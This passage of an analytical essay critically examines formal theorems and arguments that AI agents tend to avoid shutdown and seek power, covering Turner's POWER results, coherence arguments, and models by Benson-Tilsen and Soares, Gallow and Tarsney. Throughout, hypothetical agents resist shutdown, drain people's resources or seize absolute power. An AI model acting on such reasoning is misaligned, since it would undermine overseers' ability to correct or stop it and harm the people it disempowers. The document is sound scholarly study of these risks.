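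One reader of the forum post *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* objected that the subjective choice had only moved to the interface. The reader argued that an engineer could encode Pac-Man with three states (the start, the red ghost and living happily ever after), and avoiding the ghost would then not be power-seeking. Turner replied that he was not claiming there was only one correct encoding. He said that to predict what agents will do, we should consider the encodings we might give them and the goals we expect to assign under each one.

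This reply answers the charge that the modeller can draw the graph however they like, since the number of shutdown states a given machine can distinguish is a fact about that machine. But we can't learn from the encoding whether the machine values those states independently. Two images from a robot's camera can differ by a single pixel and so count as two states, though hardly anyone would expect the robot to value them independently. Turner's own procedure requires information about likely goals as well as a graph, and the theorem doesn't provide that information. Thorstad's second alternative is therefore still a problem for anyone who wants to predict behaviour by counting states.

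### Ofer's counterexamples

The most persistent critic of the theorems' scope was a forum commenter called Ofer, who reported spending more than forty hours on the paper and its earlier versions. Ofer's general complaint was that readers had to read about twenty definitions and still could not easily tell which environments the theorems applied to.

In one counterexample, a student writes about every action on a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, different sequences of actions never lead to the same state. The state graph becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point, and if the rewards are independent, POWER is equal everywhere. The same happens in the corridor if we give the agent two buttons and a log that keeps recording which button it presses, even after the agent is off. After three presses there are eight possible logs, four beginning with the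 off switch and four with the door. The off switch no longer closes off any options, so the agent no longer has that reason to avoid it.

Turner agreed that most reward functions in such a tree favour no particular action, but he thought the log was strange because it has to keep recording the choices of an agent that has been destroyed. A security camera would not do this, because a destroyed robot cannot affect the recording. Ofer replied that we could imagine a robot sealed in a box, which would be effectively dead but could still make choices.

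Turner also argued that the goals people give to machines would mostly not depend on the log, and that the original tendency remains for those goals. This seems right, but it is a point about which goals are likely, not about the graph, and the result still changes with the kind of utility function. The final paper's theorems are consistent with the example, because each branch of a regular tree contains a copy of the other, so equally many utility functions favor each branch.

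Ofer gave a more realistic version in which a sales chatbot's state is the text of its conversation with a customer. Turner said optimal policies had no particular tendencies in that environment. Ofer pointed out that if the chatbot's reward was the customer's payments, and some message could hack the customer and lead to control of most of the world's computers, then an optimal policy would send that message or do something at least as profitable. Turner answered that this was about one reward function, whereas instrumental convergence is about most of them. Both points can be true, because optimal policies in an environment can have no general tendency towards power even if an optimal policy for the one goal a company chose is disastrous.

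Another counterexample is a version of Pac-Man in which at least one ghost always moves at random. If the player runs into a ghost immediately, the game is certain to end on one particular screen. A player who survives longer has no certain final screen, because the screen includes the random ghost's position. Swapping states can move a probability of 1 from one screen to another, but can't split it into two probabilities of 1/2. The larger set of outcomes therefore contains no copy of the smaller one, and the theorem does not apply.

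That leaves open whether the conclusion is false or merely unproved in such environments, and a small example helps. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to ending A, or take one of two other actions. One leads to B or C on the toss of a coin, and the other leads to D or E in the same way. If the five rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown is best with probability 23/60, or about 38%, so the agent still usually avoids it. But suppose the rewards are 1, 1, 0.9, 0 and 0 in some order. There are thirty ways of assigning them:

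| Reward for shutdown (A) | Assignments | Favour shutdown | Favour avoiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| All | 30 | 16 | 14 |

Here most variants favour shutdown, because a guaranteed reward of 1 beats any coin toss that could end badly, and randomness prevents the agent from choosing the best ending. When rewards are evenly spread, the agent still tends to avoid shutdown on average, but the general claim about every set of variants no longer holds.

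The final paper partly concedes this. It says the theorems apply to stochastic environments, which is true whenever the symmetry holds, but it adds that irregular randomness can make the similarity requirement hard to satisfy. The authors hope later work will handle sets of outcomes that are "almost similar". They still present the Pac-Man result without saying that it holds only if the ghosts are predictable.

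A one-way street illustrates Ofer's objection about reversible actions and loops. A car can stop for good at any of five places or drive on to the next, and the last place represents being shut down. With independent rewards and a patient driver, the first place is best with probability 1/5, so most goals, four out of five, favour driving on. But POWER is higher for staying, at 5/6 against 4/5, because staying keeps all five places available and driving on leaves only four.

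Turner replied that the theorem about long-run outcomes gets this case right. Only one car in five ends up at the last place, so most avoid shutdown, even though they move towards it at first. He agreed that the paper needed to state the general condition he was relying on. The final version does so in its passage about forks, with a warning that the theorem describes where agents tend to end up, not which actions they take to get there. Turner also conceded that an earlier draft had a poorly worded sentence, which said that keeping strictly more control over the future was "always" power-seeking and useful for most goals.

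They also argued about a robot in a room with a vase. The draft suggested that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase, because breaking it reduces the agent's options. Ofer objected that for every reward function that favours an intact vase, there is a matching one that favours a broken vase, and the rest favour neither. Turner explained that he had meant only that most agents would not break the vase immediately, since they could still break it later. The final paper adds the word "immediately". As in Pac-Man, the theorem supports only the claim that agents tend to delay an irreversible step, and many of those agents will eventually take it.

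Ofer was right that the theorems cover fewer environments than a reader of the abstract would expect. The counterexamples don't refute the 2021 theorems, because each either breaks a stated condition or produces a result that the theorems allow. But they show that the conditions are demanding. The agent must have a choice that leads to different sets of options, the larger set must contain an exact copy of the smaller one, and randomness in the environment must not break the correspondence between them.

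### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad objects that even if real environments meet these conditions, and most reward functions would lead an optimal agent to avoid shutdown, the argument for catastrophe still needs a premise about permanent disempowerment. The theorem most naturally supports the claim that an agent that already has such dangerous goals would resist being turned off. That claim helps answer people who say we could always turn the agent off, and Thorstad accepts that it is an important part of the overall argument. But it doesn't explain why the agent would have dangerous goals. He calls this fault "premise shifting".

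Turner and colleagues address the missing step with a conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents in the environment. Ofer noticed that an earlier version of the paper went further and presented a theorem as showing that farsighted agents will usually acquire resources.

Thorstad considers two ways to support the conjecture. One is that an agent that wants to keep its options open will need as many resources as it can get, partly to stop people from closing them off. He answers with a point from Gallow, whose own formal work also finds some bias towards keeping options open. Disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, for instance by leaving it fewer other agents to interact with. And even an agent that values its options may not value them enough to cause a catastrophe to keep them.

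The other way is to argue from POWER directly, since agents gain POWER by preserving their options. But an agent with high POWER is just well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales also has a reason to be well placed. We can't say whether an agent's success would be bad for people unless we know what it is trying to achieve.

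People have no separate role in the theorem. Any people in the environment are part of the rule that determines the next state. The paper's discussion says that agents which maximise average reward would generally stop us from deactivating them "if physically possible". To derive this from the corollary, we would have to specify an environment in which people try to press the switch and the agent can stop them, then check that the required symmetry holds there.

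Thorstad's objection is more damaging to people who cite the theorem as proof of catastrophic risk than to its authors. Turner and colleagues state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. They did expect their main conclusions to carry over from optimal policies to trained systems, but Turner later disavowed using the paper in this way.

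## The assumption of coherent utilities

Every agent in Turner and colleagues' theorems maximises a single reward function. Amodei regards this kind of single-mindedness as a hidden assumption, but many people in AI safety have thought it needs little defence, because they expect any capable agent to end up with consistent preferences.

### What coherence requires

"Coherent" usually refers to conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s for an agent choosing between lotteries. A lottery is any option whose possible outcomes each have a given probability, such as walking into a room where the desk may or may not be free.

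Preferences are complete if, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They satisfy independence if mixing both options with the same third one, at the same odds, never changes which the agent prefers. For example, an agent that prefers A to B must also prefer a ticket that pays A on heads and C on tails to a ticket that pays B on heads and C on tails. They are continuous if, whenever the agent ranks B between A and C, it is indifferent between B and some gamble between A and C.

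Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet these conditions has a utility function and always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. We can find the utilities by offering the agent gambles. Suppose the agent in the corridor ranks the desk first, being off second and the window third. We give the desk a utility of 1 and the window 0, then find the probability of the desk being free at which the agent is indifferent between entering and switching itself off. If that probability is 1/2, being off has a utility of 1/2. Doubling these utilities and adding 1 gives the 3, 2 and 1 used earlier, which represent the same preferences.

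People often violate independence. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million is more than 0.10 times the utility of $5 million. The second choice implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both.

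The theorem doesn't restrict which outcomes get high utilities. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the power-seeking paper, has pointed out that the theorem would add little if an AI system could predict everything with certainty. Most of its conditions concern probabilities, and without them we would know only that the system can rank outcomes consistently. Such a system would presumably be no less dangerous than one that had to deal with chance, so it would be odd if the danger followed from the theorem.

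### The argument from money pumps

To argue that capable agents will meet the conditions, people usually describe a money pump, a series of trades that takes money from an incoherent agent and gives it nothing in return. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a cherry to a banana, and an apple to a cherry, and will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers. After trading its apple for a banana, the banana for a cherry, and the cherry for an apple, it has an apple again and three cents less.

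The argument from money pumps to dangerous AI goes roughly as follows:

1. If no utility function represents an agent's preferences, the agent will in some situations make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards.
2. Sufficiently capable agents will not make such choices.
3. Sufficiently capable agents will therefore maximise expected utility.
4. Agents that maximise expected utility pursue goals in the world, and so usually have reasons to gain power and avoid shutdown.

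The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the first premise in *There are no coherence theorems*. He argues that no theorem shows that agents are liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent them as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, for example, proved that we can represent agents with certain preferences as maximising expected utility. They didn't prove that agents with other preferences are liable to follow dominated strategies, so that claim needs a separate argument with its own assumptions.

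Thornley concentrates on completeness. An agent might have no preference between a holiday in the mountains and one by the sea. Adding $10 to the mountain holiday makes that holiday better, but the agent still has no preference between the two. Its preferences are incomplete. If it were indifferent, the extra $10 would make it prefer the mountains.

Now suppose the agent has the mountain holiday with $10 and somebody offers the sea instead. It has no preference between them, so it may accept. If somebody then offers the mountain holiday without the $10, it may accept that too, and it will have lost $10 for nothing. But the agent can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, a policy that Thornley describes. It will then refuse the second trade and go to the sea. It never has to act against its preferences, because it did not prefer the mountain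 holiday without the $10 to the sea.

The same policy works less well for the agent with the fruit. After trading its apple for a banana, it would have to refuse a cherry because it ranks cherries below apples, even though it prefers the cherry to the banana it is holding. So the policy protects agents with circular preferences only by making them act against one of those preferences. Agents with incomplete preferences don't have this problem.

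One reader of *There are no coherence theorems*, who had written a book defending money-pump arguments, replied that the holidaymaker has no reason to refuse the second trade, because the holiday with $10 is no longer available and the holiday without it isn't worse than any remaining option. On this view, an agent's choice should depend only on what is still possible. The reader added that an agent can also avoid the loss by completing its preferences, so wanting to avoid the loss doesn't by itself justify Thornley's policy.

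Thornley answered that his claim was about what advanced artificial agents might do. If two policies both avoid the loss, the fact that an agent avoids it doesn't show that its preferences are complete. This seems right, even if the reader is also right about rationality. Adam Bales examined much the same argument in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023) and also concluded that it fails.

Other readers doubted that capable agents would find it worthwhile to remove every incoherence. Comparing every option with every other takes a lot of computation, and an agent that filled the gaps in its preferences carelessly could introduce a cycle. It is also unclear who would run a money pump on a superintelligence. One reader countered that the usual prediction is only that advanced systems will be too coherent for us to rely on their incoherence to shut them down. Supporting this weaker prediction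 requires evidence about how coherent real systems are rather than a theorem.

### Why any behaviour can be coherent

In 2018, Shah objected to the step from maximising expected utility to pursuing goals, on the grounds that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. For example, a robot might just twitch on the floor. For every possible history of the world so far, there is something this robot would do next. We can define a utility function that awards 1 at each step if the robot does exactly that and 0 otherwise. The robot gets the maximum at every step, so it maximises expected utility.

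In the money pump, too, the agent that paid three cents to get its apple back may have wanted exactly that sequence of trades. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. This person wanted to spend time in Paris and come back, so the airline hasn't exploited them. If preferences can be about whole histories, nobody can show from an agent's behaviour alone that it is incoherent.

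A defender can rule out such preferences by requiring that the agent care only about the fruit and money it has at the end, which makes the circular trades a waste. But this requirement is an assumption about what the agent wants, and it doesn't follow from completeness, transitivity, independence or continuity.

Some defenders reply that strange preferences over histories don't matter, because developers reward AI systems for results, and a system that traded in circles would score badly. Shah doesn't object to arguments of this kind, and he thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems, but he notes that such arguments rely on a fact about developers and training. The AI Impacts overview page *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly says that coherence is consistent with any behaviour and doesn't logically require goal-directedness.

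### Pressure towards coherence

Grace, who wrote the 2021 article for the research organisation AI Impacts, accepts that a coherent agent could in principle do anything. But she thinks the relevant question is what such agents will probably do. Coherence could make some behaviour much more likely without making any other behaviour impossible.

She also argues that an agent can look coherent from outside and still have conflicting preferences. For example, two couples might each be sitting in a parked car, one because they enjoy it and the other because they can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars stay still, but the second couple has a reason to settle their disagreement, and once they do, their car will probably move.

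An assistant program can have a similar conflict. In Grace's example, the program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. If the program contains something like a preference for saving the user's money and a preference for better memberships, and weighs them differently each time, it has a reason to change, even though we could describe it as wanting exactly this series of purchases. Its developers also have a reason to change it, and a rival program without this fault may replace it.

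Grace guesses that such changes usually make an agent more goal-directed. Suppose an agent will sometimes trade fifteen blue balls for a red one and sometimes only ten. It is more likely to settle on a fixed rate of about twelve than to start wanting one exact sequence of trades. At a fixed rate it wastes less, so it gets more of what it wanted.

She doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that after hundreds of thousands of years under it, humans still choose inconsistently in Allais's example. The pressure may not apply at all to a system without anything like preferences. An agent that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays is coherent, so it is under no internal pressure to change.

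Grace's argument is a good answer to anyone who infers from Shah's construction that coherence makes no difference to behaviour. But her agents begin with preferences for things like balls, money and gym memberships. She expects real AI systems to start out caring about "money and points and clicks". If so, becoming more coherent will probably make them better at getting those things. An agent that began by caring only about its own movements could become more coherent without coming to care about such things.

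### Flipping pixels

One of Turner's examples keeps coherence fixed and changes only what the agent cares about. The agent watches a black-and-white picture and flips one pixel at each time step. If it flips pixel 1 at the first step, it "dies", and its later actions have no effect on what it observes. If it flips pixel 2 instead, it can keep flipping pixels until the last step. Nothing happens at random. In every version the agent has a utility function and maximises it, so it is fully coherent.

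In one version, utility depends on the whole sequence of pictures, which Turner calls the observation history. Only one sequence can follow death. If the picture has k pixels and there are T steps, flipping pixel 2 leaves k choices at each of the remaining T − 1 steps. Every series of choices produces a different sequence, so k^(T−1) sequences are available. For a picture of 100 by 100 pixels and 50 steps, that is 10,000^49, or 10^196.

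The permuted variants of a utility function now swap numbers between histories instead of states. If N histories are available after surviving and one after dying, at least N/(N+1) of the variants assign at least as much utility to survival as to death. With N = 10^196, at most about one variant in 10^196 is an exception. The effect also applies to actions that restrict the agent without killing it. If the first action left the agent able to flip only two of the pixels, it would have 2^49 (about 5.6 × 10^14) histories available, and flipping pixel 2 would still leave more than 10^180 times as many.

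Another version uses an MDP in which the last picture stays on the screen forever and the agent maximises its long-run average reward. That average depends only on the last picture and whether the agent is alive. With a two-by-two-pixel picture and 50 steps, Turner counts sixteen possible final pictures if the agent survives and one if it dies, so at least 16/17 of the variants favour survival.

This count seems too high. The agent must flip exactly one of the four pixels at every step, so after 50 flips of a white picture, the number of black pixels is always even. Only eight of the sixteen possible pictures satisfy this, so the share is 8/9, or about 89%, instead of 94%. Turner's conclusion still holds, since the tendency to avoid death is far weaker than with 4^49 (about 3 × 10^29) histories.

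In the remaining version, utility depends on the agent's actions as well as the pictures. A dead agent can still choose which pixel to try to flip, and although nothing happens, each series of attempts now counts as a different history. The same number of histories follow each first action, so by the symmetry argument the same number of variants favour each action, and the tendency disappears. Turner says that for a typical utility function of this kind, the best behaviour looks like random twitching.

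A picture of two pixels and three steps is small enough to check by hand. Write 0 for white and 1 for black, and start from 00. If the agent dies, it sees 10, 10, 10. If it flips pixel 2, it can see any of the following:

- 01, 11, 01
- 01, 11, 10
- 01, 00, 10
- 01, 00, 01

These four histories end in only two different pictures, 01 and 10. The agent has two more actions to choose after its first, with two options each time, so there are also four series of actions after either beginning. If all the utilities or rewards are different, the shares are as follows:

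| What the agent's utility depends on | Possibilities after death | Possibilities after survival | Share of variants favouring survival |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sequence of pictures | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Final state | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Actions and pictures | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

As the number of steps grows, the share for sequences of pictures approaches 1. The share for final states stays at 2/3, because there are never more than two final pictures. The share for actions and pictures is always 1/2.

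An experiment with chess programs shows the same mechanism outside a toy example. Beal and Smith replaced a program's evaluations of chess positions with random numbers, and found that versions that looked further ahead beat those that looked less far. The best of many random numbers is usually higher than the best of a few, so a program that looks far enough ahead tends to choose moves that leave it with many options, which is usually an advantage in chess. A program that looks only at the position after its own next move doesn't do this. As in Turner's example, the result depends on attaching values to what happens later.

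### Recording the actions

Turner points out that we can convert a utility function over actions and pictures into one over observations by adding each action to the next observation. Suppose a line of text under the picture shows which pixel the agent last tried to flip. After death, the picture stays at 10, but the text keeps changing. There are now four observation histories after death and four after survival, so the share favouring survival falls from 4/5 to 1/2, even though the agent's utility still depends only on what it observes.

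It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that agents with preferences over observations avoid death and agents with preferences over actions do not, because a modeller could remove the tendency by adding a line of text. Ofer's log of button presses raises the same difficulty, and Turner's answer in *MDPs are not subjective* applies here too. Whether a machine's observations include its own actions depends on how engineers built it. Turner adds that the number of versions of an event a machine can represent also affects which reward functions people could specify for it. If the machine's inputs don't include the text, nobody can give it a reward that depends on the text.

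Even if the text is there, the machine's utility may not depend on it. Ofer's sales chatbot, for example, can read its own earlier messages, but its utility may depend only on whether the customer pays. In the small example, if the agent gives the same utility to all four histories that show the same picture after death, they count as one, and the share favouring survival goes back to 4/5.

Turner makes a related point about worlds whose physics never erases information. In such a world, different series of actions always lead to different complete states, so the complete state records everything the agent has done. An agent that saw this state and had arbitrary preferences over every detail of it would be in the same position as one with preferences over its actions. An agent would tend to avoid death only if it couldn't see, or didn't care about, many of these details.

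The essential assumption is therefore that the agent cares about outcomes, described separately from the actions that led to them. All the agents in the pixel example are coherent, yet the tendency to avoid death can be overwhelming or absent. An agent can also avoid death without being coherent. Suppose an agent's preferences among the four surviving histories form a cycle, but it prefers each of them to the one after death. No utility function represents these preferences, but the agent will still flip pixel 2.

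Most people care about both outcomes and actions. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank, for example, may partly reflect an objection to robbery itself. An AI system could likewise want the histories that become available after flipping pixel 2 but object to the flipping itself. Either choice would be coherent. To predict which it would make, we would have to know whether its objection to the action is stronger than its desire for what follows.

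## How much must be assumed about an agent's goals

A coherent agent can want anything, so predicting what it will do requires assuming something about its goals. Three models assume progressively less. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the agent doesn't care what happens in part of the universe. Gallow draws the agent's desires at random. Tarsney also draws goals at random but assumes less about how likely each one is, so his conclusions are more hedged.

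### Draining a region

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that moves resources among the regions of a universe. Its actions in a region can consume or produce resources. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states, and it is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's states equally.

A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that gives back whatever resources it uses and at some point yields new ones. Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it could without those resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then extracts resources from the region. They prove the same for an agent that cares a little about the region, provided its gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

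Their example, the Bit Universe, is simple enough to work through with two regions. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It values a region by counting the 1s and multiplying by a weight.

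Suppose people live in a region that reads 1010 and want it to stay that way, while a factory region reads 0000. The agent gets a utility of 1 for each 1 in the factory and gives the people's region a weight of 0. If it leaves the people's region alone, the best it can do is burn two factory bits to turn the other two into 1s, for a utility of 2. If it burns all four of the people's bits, it can turn the whole factory into 1s, for a utility of 4. The agent therefore burns the people's bits, leaving their region as XXXX.

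Giving the people's region more weight changes what the agent does there, but the people never keep 1010:

| Weight of a 1 in the people's region | People's region at the end | Factory at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | XXXX | 1111 |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | 1X1X | Three 1s, one X |
| Above 1 | 1111 | One 1, three Xs |

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent in the Bit Universe interferes with the people's region whatever its values are. But this depends on the agent valuing each region only by its number of 1s, while their general model allows any function of a region's state. If the agent valued the people's region at 10 when its state was 1010 and at 0 otherwise, it would leave the people alone and accept only two 1s in the factory, for a total value of 12.

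### Is indifference the conclusion in other words?

The theorem passes the test for circularity, because an agent indifferent to the people's region may have no use for its resources. Suppose we add a third region with four bits to burn, which the agent also doesn't care about. The agent can now turn the whole factory into 1s without touching the people's region. Leaving the people alone is then one of its optimal strategies, though so is burning their bits. The result therefore also requires an agent that can still use more resources.

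This affects the paper's reply to Tipler, who had claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent could take those resources and Earth's too. To show that it would leave Earth alone, one would have to show that stripping the biosphere would use more resources than it yields. They find this implausible, since each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day. Their reply works for an agent that always wants more paperclips, but not for one whose goals can be fully satisfied, as in the example with three regions.

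An agent in the model will trade with people only while it gains more from trade than it would from force. So even if machines find cooperation profitable, as some people expect, they may turn to force if that becomes more profitable.

So the theorem does only a little more than restate the assumption of indifference. Thorstad remarks that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves expect the theorems to "seem trivial" to anyone who already finds Omohundro's arguments obvious. For anyone else, the doubtful step is assuming that a powerful agent would be indifferent to people.

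*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both researchers worked, stresses how little this assumption requires. Nobody has to program an antisocial goal, because a system that is merely indifferent to its operators' goals can have incentives to exploit those operators. On this view, a system is indifferent to people by default when its specified goal leaves them out. The paper being announced doesn't argue for this default directly. Its closest argument is that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, so an agent that pushes the universe to an extreme is unlikely to satisfy them.

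Thorstad objects that these claims go well beyond the theorems. He adds that the agent's designers presumably choose the weights and could easily give the human region a large one. In the two-region example, that would turn 1010 into 1111. Thorstad's remedy is incomplete, because a large weight doesn't protect people if the agent measures the wrong thing. But he is right that the model gives no reason to expect designers to choose either a low weight or a bad measure.

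### Desires drawn at random

A theorist who doesn't want to assume indifference can try assuming nothing about the agent's goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires nobody knows. A function represents her desires by assigning a number to every complete way the world could be. Gallow spreads probabilities over all such functions, specifies a decision for her to face, and works out which act an ideally rational Sia would probably choose.

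Gallow proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each, so showing that some desires favour an act doesn't show that Sia is likely to choose it. He therefore uses probabilities, and counts an act as convergent if Sia's chance of choosing it from a menu of n acts is better than 1/n. This is a weak requirement, since a 26% chance is enough when there are four acts.

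Even so, Gallow finds only three biases. Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or acquiring resources.

The bias against chance can even favour shutdown. In the earlier coin-toss example with random rewards, shutdown was the only one of three actions with a certain ending, and it was best about 38% of the time. The agent therefore usually avoids shutdown, yet shutting down passes Gallow's test, because 38% is more than one in three. Shutdown is best this often because the best of three options usually has a high value, and a single random reward is more often very high or very low than the average of two.

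The bias towards later choices is simpler to explain. If an act leads to more choices, more of Sia's possible plans begin with it. But such an act may also leave more to chance, so this bias can conflict with the bias against leaving things to chance. When a reader raised a case of this kind, Gallow admitted that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

The bias towards preserving desires is also in dispute. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

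Gallow accepts that we can define power so that it is always useful, for instance as the ability to pursue one's ends without any downside. But he points out that birthday candles without any downside are useful in the same sense, and we don't expect a superintelligence to use them. If power instead means having more options, it can have drawbacks, since more options take longer to consider and other agents may resent whoever has them.

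Pursuing power may also be irrational even when having it would be useful. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first will just delay the milk. Some people have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligence could acquire resources so easily that the drawbacks would hardly matter. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so they are still assuming something about Sia's desires. This seems only partly right, because a machine that can acquire a factory in a minute instead of a year has more time left for almost anything else it might want to do.

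### Tarsney's decision trees

Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence, although he assumes very little about how the random goals arise. His agent faces a decision tree, a finite diagram of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. Each strategy is a lottery over the outcomes, so at every position in the tree the agent has a set of lotteries to choose from. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities depend only on the final outcomes.

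Tarsney places three conditions on the distribution of utility functions:

- It is symmetric: every permuted variant of a utility function is as likely as the original.
- It is regular: every range of utility functions has some chance, however small.
- The agent almost certainly doesn't value all outcomes equally, since such an agent would have no goals.

He doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent, and he counts a tendency as convergent only if it holds for every distribution that meets the conditions.

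Under Tarsney's simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. He proves that a random agent choosing between two such positions is more likely than not to take the more powerful one. It can't lose by doing so, and it gains with some utility functions.

A more demanding definition gives a stronger result. Suppose one position gives the agent an equal chance of outcomes A, B and C. Another lets it pick a favourite, which gets a probability of 1/2 while the other two get 1/4 each. The equal-chance lottery lies strictly inside the set that the agent can reach from the second position, because the agent can shift the odds in any direction. Any agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes will therefore prefer the second position. If A, B and C are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, the extra control raises the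 agent's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.625. The agent would accept a risk of up to 20% of getting C to obtain that control.

In practice, few choices are like this, because most options rule out something that others allow. Like Turner and colleagues, Tarsney therefore also considers positions that we can compare only after relabelling the outcomes. If one set of lotteries contains a relabelled copy of another, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the first set as the second. If the copy lies strictly inside the first set, the agent is again more likely than not to choose the first set.

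Tarsney quotes Gallow's remark about definitions that make the value of power tautological. He replies that his results are elementary but not tautologies, and that they cover several of the usual instrumental goals. For example, free information never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore it. A dead agent has only one lottery over outcomes available to it, so if a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, it has at least as much power as a dead one.

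The argument for survival works only if being dead and being alive but idle lead to the same outcomes. Tarsney calls this a modest idealisation. In Gallow's model, however, they are different worlds, and Sia might prefer the one in which she no longer exists. The argument therefore depends on what the modeller allows an agent to care about.

### Options that nobody can rank

Tarsney also proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of positions. A version of his proof with three outcomes is easy to check. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. The other lets it raise one outcome to 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each. Take an agent that is easy to please, with utilities of 1, 1 and 0, and one that is hard to please, with utilities of 1, 0 and 0:

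| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy to please | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the bad outcome, while one that is hard to please mainly wants a better chance of the good outcome. If the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, the agent prefers to rule out one outcome whenever the middle outcome is worth more than 1/3. This happens two times out of three when all three utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. But another distribution could satisfy all of Tarsney's conditions and still make nearly every agent hard to please, so no ranking of the two positions would predict the more likely choice under both distributions.

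We can still invent a measure that ranks the two positions. Tarsney considers taking the highest probability the agent could give to each set of outcomes, then averaging over all the sets. The average is about 0.69 for an agent that can rule an outcome out and 0.65 for one that can raise an outcome's probability. But in a population of agents that are hard to please, most would choose the position with the lower score. POWER also assigns a number to every state, but only after somebody has chosen a distribution of rewards.

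The prediction is firmer when the agent can get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better under any utility function, so it doesn't matter whether the agent is easy to please. Suppose an agent that now has an equal chance of three outcomes can try to seize absolute power, at some risk of ending up with the worst of them. On the same scale from 0 to 1, its present position is worth at most 2/3 and absolute power is worth 1, so every agent would accept any risk below one in three.

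Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive as absolute power, but an agent that is already well placed may still decline it. Suppose there are a hundred outcomes, 99 of them excellent, and the agent has an equal chance of each. It would accept a risk of only about 1% to gain such power. Tarsney adds that instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting how an agent will behave in a world of many competing powers, where nobody can come close to absolute power and seeking it is dangerous.

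### Nothing from nothing

Thorstad concludes from Gallow's work that worrying power-seeking follows only from more substantive assumptions about the agents. The region model fits this lesson. Its conclusion is the most alarming of the three, and it rests on the assumption that the agent doesn't care about people, or cares about them too little or in the wrong way.

Tarsney's result about absolute power assumes almost nothing about which outcomes the agent prefers, yet it supports a fairly strong prediction about what the agent will do. It does assume that a single agent could gain such extensive control at an acceptable risk, which is a substantive assumption about the agent's situation. We can investigate this by studying the economy, weapons and computer security, without guessing at a machine's motives. So strong conclusions need substantive assumptions, but these don't all have to be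 about motives.

The lesson does hold, however, for conclusions about harm. An agent with absolute power might use it to cure diseases, and one agent's power does not always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza, all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested. By his definition, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. He thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way, but he leaves it to others to prove when an agent would try to disempower the rest.

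### Does symmetry express ignorance?

Tarsney justifies the symmetry condition as a way of representing ignorance. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we have no reason to think that it prefers one outcome to another. Philosophers call this reasoning the principle of indifference. A familiar problem is that the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities, as it did when we split shutdown into nine states. If we knew nothing about the agent's goals, we would have no reason to prefer one division to another. Symmetry represents ignorance only relative to a list of outcomes, and choosing the list requires some idea of which differences the agent might care about.

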